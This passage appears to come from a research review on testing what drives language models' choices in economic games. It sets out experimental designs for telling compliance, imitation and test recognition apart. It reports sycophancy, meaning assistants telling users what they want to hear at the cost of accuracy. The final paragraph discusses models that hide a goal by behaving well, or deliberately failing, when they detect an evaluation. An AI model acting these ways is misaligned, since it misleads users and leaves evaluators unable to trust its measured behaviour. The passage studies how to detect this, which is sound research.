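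**Compliance.** Developers train chatbots on human judgements of their answers, so a model may make the offer that users would approve of. Cook and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2025), who found that five leading assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. An experimenter could test for compliance in a game by keeping the payoffs and instructions fixed and varying a remark elsewhere in the prompt, such as that the user admires tough negotiators or volunteers for a charity. The offers should shift to match the remark if the model is complying, but stay the same if it is pursuing a goal about payoffs.

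Evidence from personas is mixed. The models that Abels and colleagues tested followed their personas closely, but GPT-4o kept cooperating in Lu and colleagues' games whatever its persona. A remark is also a weaker signal than an instruction, so a model could follow a persona but not respond to a remark.

**Imitation.** A model trained to continue human text may answer as a typical participant would. If so, its choices should match its own forecast of what participants do, including their mistakes. The experimenter can ask for the choice and the forecast in separate conversations, over many games with different payoffs, and check whether the forecast or the suspected goal predicts the choices better.

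In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover far more often than it predicted others would, so it was not simply reproducing its stated forecast of an ordinary participant. The lack of variation in many models' choices also counts against imitation of people in general, because people differ from one another. It is weaker evidence against imitation of one particular person, such as the polite and considerate character that developers train a chatbot to play. Asking the model to predict both what such a character would do and what an average participant would do could help separate these two forms of imitation.

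**Recognition of a test.** A model may choose differently because it detects that it is being evaluated. An experiment can check this by keeping the story and payoffs the same and varying only the signs of a test, such as the words "participant" and "experiment", or by placing the same decision inside a real piece of work. Salecha and colleagues (2024), cited by Cook and colleagues, found that GPT-4 described itself on personality questionnaires as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone might judge its answers. This result doesn't establish whether offers in games shift in the same way, because dividing money is different from describing oneself.

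Cook and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Gui and Toubia (2023) to tell the model what the experiment varies. If every version of the prompt contains the same explanation, recognition is less likely to explain why the model's choices differ between versions, though it may still affect its choices in all of them. The explanation could also increase compliance by revealing what the researchers hope to find.

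Recognizing a test differs from the other rival explanations because a model with a goal might have a reason to behave differently when tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or deliberately fail an evaluation, when that served its purposes. If a model shared equally in obvious experiments and kept everything in ordinary work, its offers in experiments would be a poor guide to its offers elsewhere. The difference would fit equally well with a selfish model that hides its goal or a model with no goal that has learned one habit for experiments and another for work.
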